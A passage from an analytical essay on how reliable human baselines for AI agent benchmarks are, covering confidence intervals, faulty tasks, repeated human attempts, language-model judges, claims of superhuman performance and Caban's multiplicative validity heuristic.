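Two of the trials give rough values for the unknowns. Jang and colleagues had already confirmed that each new VideoWebArena task could be done, yet people passed only 73.9 percent of the ones they attempted, so the human pass rate on sound tasks can evidently be far below 100 percent.

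GAIA's validation allows an estimate of *f*, the rate at which annotators match the author's answer on faulty questions. Of every 100 draft questions, 32 were not valid as written. One of the two new annotators matched the author's answer on 14 of these, and neither did on the other 18. The two annotators therefore gave 64 answers to faulty questions, of which 14, or 22 percent, matched. The true rate is probably higher, because a faulty question counted as valid if both annotators happened to match the author.

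### How much a sample can narrow the range

The calculations so far treat 90 percent as exact, but a different sample of tasks would have produced a somewhat different score. If people pass 90 of 100 randomly chosen tasks, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 83 to 94 percent. (Intervals calculated this way contain the true rate for about 95 of 100 samples.) At the lower end, as many as 17 percent of the tasks could be impossible, or 35 percent could have a fault that half of people get past.

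The same formula, known as Wilson's, gives a range of 84 to 92 percent for VisualWebArena. For WebArena, it gives 71 to 84 percent for the graduate students and 80 to 93 percent for the later group. These two ranges overlap, so the results are less inconsistent than they appear from the scores of 78 and 88 percent alone.

Even a perfect score leaves some doubt about whether every task is solvable. If 5 percent of a large benchmark's tasks were unsolvable, a random sample of 60 would miss all of them slightly less than one time in twenty, so 60 successes out of 60 are still compatible with about 5 percent of tasks being unsolvable. RoboWits has only 200 tasks, so the same standard gives a slightly lower limit of eight unsolvable tasks, or 4 percent, all among the 140 that nobody attempted.

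These intervals assume that the tasks were drawn at random from the full list. They are too narrow if the builders pick a few templates and take several tasks from each, since tasks from one template tend to share faults. For example, if the 100 tasks consist of four from each of 25 templates, and the correlation between results within a template is 0.5, a standard correction divides the sample size by 1 + (4 − 1) × 0.5, or 2.5. The 100 tasks then give only as much information as 40 independent ones, and the interval widens to 77–96 percent.

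Taking one task per template, as Zhou and colleagues did for WebArena, avoids this problem, but the interval then applies to an average over templates.

Lin and colleagues expanded 30 seed tasks into RoboWits' 200, so the 60 successes include many on variations of the same ideas. Sixty successes on unrelated tasks would be stronger evidence that people could solve tasks built from a new seed.

More tasks can't make up for having too few people. In the OmniSmartHome trial, Jung and colleagues gave each of their two participants a different set of 200 episodes. If one scored lower than the other, nobody could tell whether that person was less careful or had harder episodes. Suppose one scored 87 percent and the other 77. With only two people, the standard confidence interval for the average person's score would extend 64 points either side of 82 percent, which is too wide to be useful.

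If five participants' scores had a standard deviation of 8 points, the interval would still extend about 10 points on either side, however many tasks each person attempted. This is a serious problem for comparing an agent with people in general, but it matters much less for showing that tasks are solvable.

### What a second and third attempt add

Repeating the failed tasks is a cheap way to separate people's mistakes from broken tasks. Suppose a benchmark has 200 tasks, of which 5 percent are broken so that everyone fails them, and people pass 80 percent of the sound ones. One person attempts each task. A second person then tries the tasks that the first failed, and a third tries those that both failed:

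| Failures in a row | Broken tasks remaining | Sound tasks remaining | Chance that a remaining task is broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 38 | 21% |
| 2 | 10 | 7.6 | 57% |
| 3 | 10 | 1.5 | 87% |

A single failure on a task is probably the person's mistake, but three failures probably mean the task is broken. The two extra rounds add only about 66 attempts to the original 200 and leave about a dozen tasks for someone to examine.

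The calculation assumes that the three failures are independent, which is too optimistic if some sound tasks are much harder than others. Suppose people pass only 20 percent of the hardest tenth of the sound tasks and about 87 percent of the rest, so the average is still 80 percent. A task that three people fail is then only about 50 percent likely to be broken, so the builders would still need to look at why people failed. Three attempts by one person would be even less independent, since someone who misreads the instruction once may well misread it again.

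If two people attempt every task, the builders can also estimate *b* and *s* separately. Assume again that people always fail faulty tasks. The number of tasks that both people pass, divided by the number that exactly one passes, should then equal *s*/(2(1 − *s*)). In the example, both people would pass about 122 of the 200 tasks and exactly one would pass about 61. This two-to-one ratio gives an *s* of 80 percent and a *b* of 5 percent. With one attempt per task, the builders would know only that people scored 76 percent.

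GAIA's data can test this method. Both annotators matched the question's author on 55 percent of draft questions, and only one did on another 27 percent. From these figures, the formula gives a pass rate of 80 percent on sound questions and estimates that 15 percent of questions were faulty. But the researchers considered why the answers differed and put the faulty share at 32 percent. The formula assumes that nobody passes a faulty question, so it counts many disagreements caused by faulty questions as human errors. Scores from repeated attempts therefore can't replace reading the failures, and they don't reveal a checker that accepts wrong answers.

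### Agents that score above ninety percent

Suppose people score 90 percent on a benchmark and an agent scores 93 percent on the same tasks. If every task is sound, the agent made fewer mistakes than the people. But if 10 percent of the tasks are impossible to pass honestly, the people made no mistakes, and the agent must have passed some tasks for the wrong reason, perhaps by reproducing an incorrect reference answer. The scores alone don't show whether the agent is more capable or benefited from the benchmark's faults.

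Faulty tasks also make it hard to rank two agents that score above 90 percent. On a benchmark of 300 tasks, scores of 92 and 94 percent differ by six tasks. If 5 percent of the tasks are faulty, the results on 15 of them may have little to do with ability, which is more than enough to reverse the order.

Chance could also explain such a lead. For example, the two agents might get different results on 20 tasks, with the leader doing better on 13 and worse on seven. If the agents were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in four.

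Some benchmarks use a language model to judge attempts, which adds another source of error. For WebDS, Hsu and colleagues asked computer science undergraduates to rate 400 attempts independently, and the judge's verdicts on success or failure matched theirs 93 percent of the time. Hsu and colleagues also ran the judge five times on 800 tasks, and it gave the same verdict every time on 96.3 percent of them. A judge this accurate can show that an agent scoring 22 percent is far behind people scoring 90 percent, but it isn't accurate enough to rank agents at 91 and 95 percent, because it might make more mistakes on one agent's attempts than on the other's.

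Calling an agent "superhuman" requires still more evidence. The confidence interval around a human score of 90 out of 100 includes 93 percent, so an agent that scores 93 percent may not be better than people like the participants. The participants may have been students using unfamiliar software, or people who built the benchmark. Their average score also includes careless mistakes, whereas "superhuman" suggests that the agent can do things that skilled people can't. To support the claim, developers would have to give experts and agents the same version of the tasks, check that the tasks are sound, and review the passes as well as the failures.

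### A review of 115 human baselines

Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue more broadly against claims of superhuman performance. They drew on research about measurement and AI evaluation to recommend how to design, carry out and report human baselines. They turned these recommendations into a checklist and used it to review 115 baselines for foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which most agents run.

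They found shortcomings throughout the methods in use and concluded that existing baselines are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to measure differences between people and AI reliably. Researchers can also use the checklist when planning a new trial.

The trials of agent benchmarks have similar problems with sampling, recruitment and reporting. Nobody can calculate a confidence interval for the 90 percent human score on WebDS without knowing the size of the sample. The trials for VisualWebArena and VideoWebArena used people who had helped to build the benchmarks. The forum post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed updated* points out that it's unclear which set of puzzles the published ARC-AGI-2 average of 60 percent covers.

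*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), another reporting standard, covers tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities and asks for some of the missing information. Developers are asked to publish human performance statistics and any differences between the human and AI tests. If the human figure is neither an average nor the same measure as the model's, they must justify it. That rule would have applied to ARC-AGI-3's launch, when the human and model figures were on different scales. Developers without a human baseline must explain why and offer another way to interpret the score, such as results from earlier models.

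Poor reporting is also common in the neighbouring field of text generation, where people often rate the quality of long texts. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026) checked papers from 2023 to 2025 against 37 questions and found that many left out important details of their human evaluations. The real gaps are probably larger, because the reviewers gave credit for any information on a point, even inadequate information. They recommend 20 of their criteria as a minimum for future papers.

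With complete reporting, readers could calculate intervals and spot unfair comparisons. They still could not tell how many tasks are faulty if each task had only one attempt and nobody investigated the failures.

### Multiplying the errors together

Faulty tasks are only one source of error in an agent's score. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, proposes a model of how errors from three stages of an evaluation combine. Each stage gets a value between 0 and 1. *V*₁ measures how well the tasks represent the ability that the benchmark is meant to test, *V*₂ how closely simulated users match real ones, and *V*₃ how well the judge's verdicts agree with an independent human standard. The validity of the whole evaluation is then at most the product of the three:

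*V*(total) ≤ *V*₁ × *V*₂ × *V*₃

If the stages lose 30, 20 and 25 percent of their validity, the evaluation's validity is at most 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.75, or 0.42. Three moderately good stages can therefore make a poor evaluation, and a benchmark's builders may not notice if they check only one stage at a time.

However, the formula has serious problems as a way to calculate validity. Caban presents it as a heuristic, and it assumes that the stages fail independently. Suppose that 20 of 100 tasks are badly designed and the checker gives wrong verdicts on the same 20. The other 80 are fine, but the formula sets the limit at 64 percent. Caban also warns that using one company's models at every stage can introduce shared biases and make the limit too high.

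The three values also measure different things. *V*₃, for example, measures agreement, corrected for chance. Suppose a judge and a human reviewer each pass 13 percent of attempts. They would agree 77 percent of the time even if their verdicts were unrelated, because each fails most attempts. If they actually agree 93 percent of the time, the corrected value is 0.69. This doesn't mean that only 69 percent of the verdicts are valid, and it isn't clear what multiplying this number by the other two would mean.

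Caban's estimates for actual benchmarks are rough:

| Benchmark | *V*₁ | *V*₂ | Basis for *V*₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench | 0.62 | 0.80 or 0.88 | 38% of airline tasks passed by doing nothing |
| OSWorld | 0.72 | 1.00 | Scores 28% too low in the Chrome section |
| SWE-bench | 0.59 | 1.00 | 41% of leaderboard changed with extra tests |
| WebArena | 0.97 | 1.00 | Scores wrong by 1.4 to 5.2% |

Caban's table labels the τ-bench rows as retail tasks, but the 38 percent comes from the airline tasks. For retail tasks the share is 6 percent, which would raise *V*₁ to 0.94. The two values of *V*₂ come from a study of the retail tasks with speakers of two varieties of American English. The SWE-bench figure measures changes in a ranking, not the share of tasks that are faulty. Caban acknowledges that only the τ-bench estimate clearly concerns the tasks rather than the checking.

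There is no *V*₃ for any of these benchmarks, so Caban calculates no total. Three of them rely on fixed rules, such as comparing a database with the expected result. A fixed rule always gives the same result for the same answer, so measuring its consistency is pointless, but that result can still be wrong. For example, a checker that looks for the word "Paris" would accept "Paris is not the capital; Madrid is" as an answer to a question about the capital of France. For the fourth, WebArena, a language model judges some of the answers, but nobody has published a comparison of its judgments with people's.

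A human trial could supply some of the missing evidence if someone reviewed the recorded attempts and compared their own verdicts with the checker's. Agents could supply the failed attempts needed to test whether the checker also accepts wrong work.

Such comparisons are uncommon. Of 55 papers on agent evaluation that Caban surveyed, 26 report no chance-corrected measure of agreement between judges. The survey deliberately included papers with different kinds of problems, so the proportion across the field may differ.

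### The case for small trials

Small trials are still worth running, partly because they take little time. At an average of 110 seconds per task, WebArena's graduate students needed about five hours to attempt 170 tasks. GAIA's more thorough process took an estimated two hours per question, or more than 900 hours for its 466 questions. A research group with a small budget can run a trial like WebArena's for almost any benchmark with short tasks.

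Even a small trial will reveal a fault that affects many tasks. If a login error made half of the tasks impossible, people could not score much above 50 percent on a random sample. A result of 90 out of 100 makes it very unlikely that more than about 17 percent of the tasks are impossible, provided the checker doesn't pass incorrect work. Benchmark builders can also learn a lot from watching a few people struggle with a confusing instruction, whatever the score.

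Modest precision was enough to show that humans outperformed agents when agents were weak. Even the lower end of the interval for the WebArena students' score, 71 percent, is far above the best agent's 14.41 percent in the same paper. A small human trial can also be better than none, since one might have exposed the wrong reference answers in τ-bench's airline tasks before release.

Most of the small trials stopped after one attempt per task, which is their main weakness. A second group working at the same pace would have needed little more than an hour to retry the 37 WebArena tasks that the students failed.
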